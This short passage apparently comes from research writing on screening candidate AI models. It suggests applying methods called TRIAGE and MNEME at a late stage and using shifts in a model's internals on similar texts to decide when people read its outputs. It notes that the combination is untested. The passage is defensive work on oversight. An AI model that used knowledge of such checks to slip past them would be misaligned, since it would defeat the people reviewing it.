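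TRIAGE and MNEME make more sense later, when only a few candidate models are left. If a model's internals change a lot on neighbouring texts, that would be a reason to have people read what the model writes about those texts. Nobody seems to have tested such a combination, so we don't know how much damage it would still miss.
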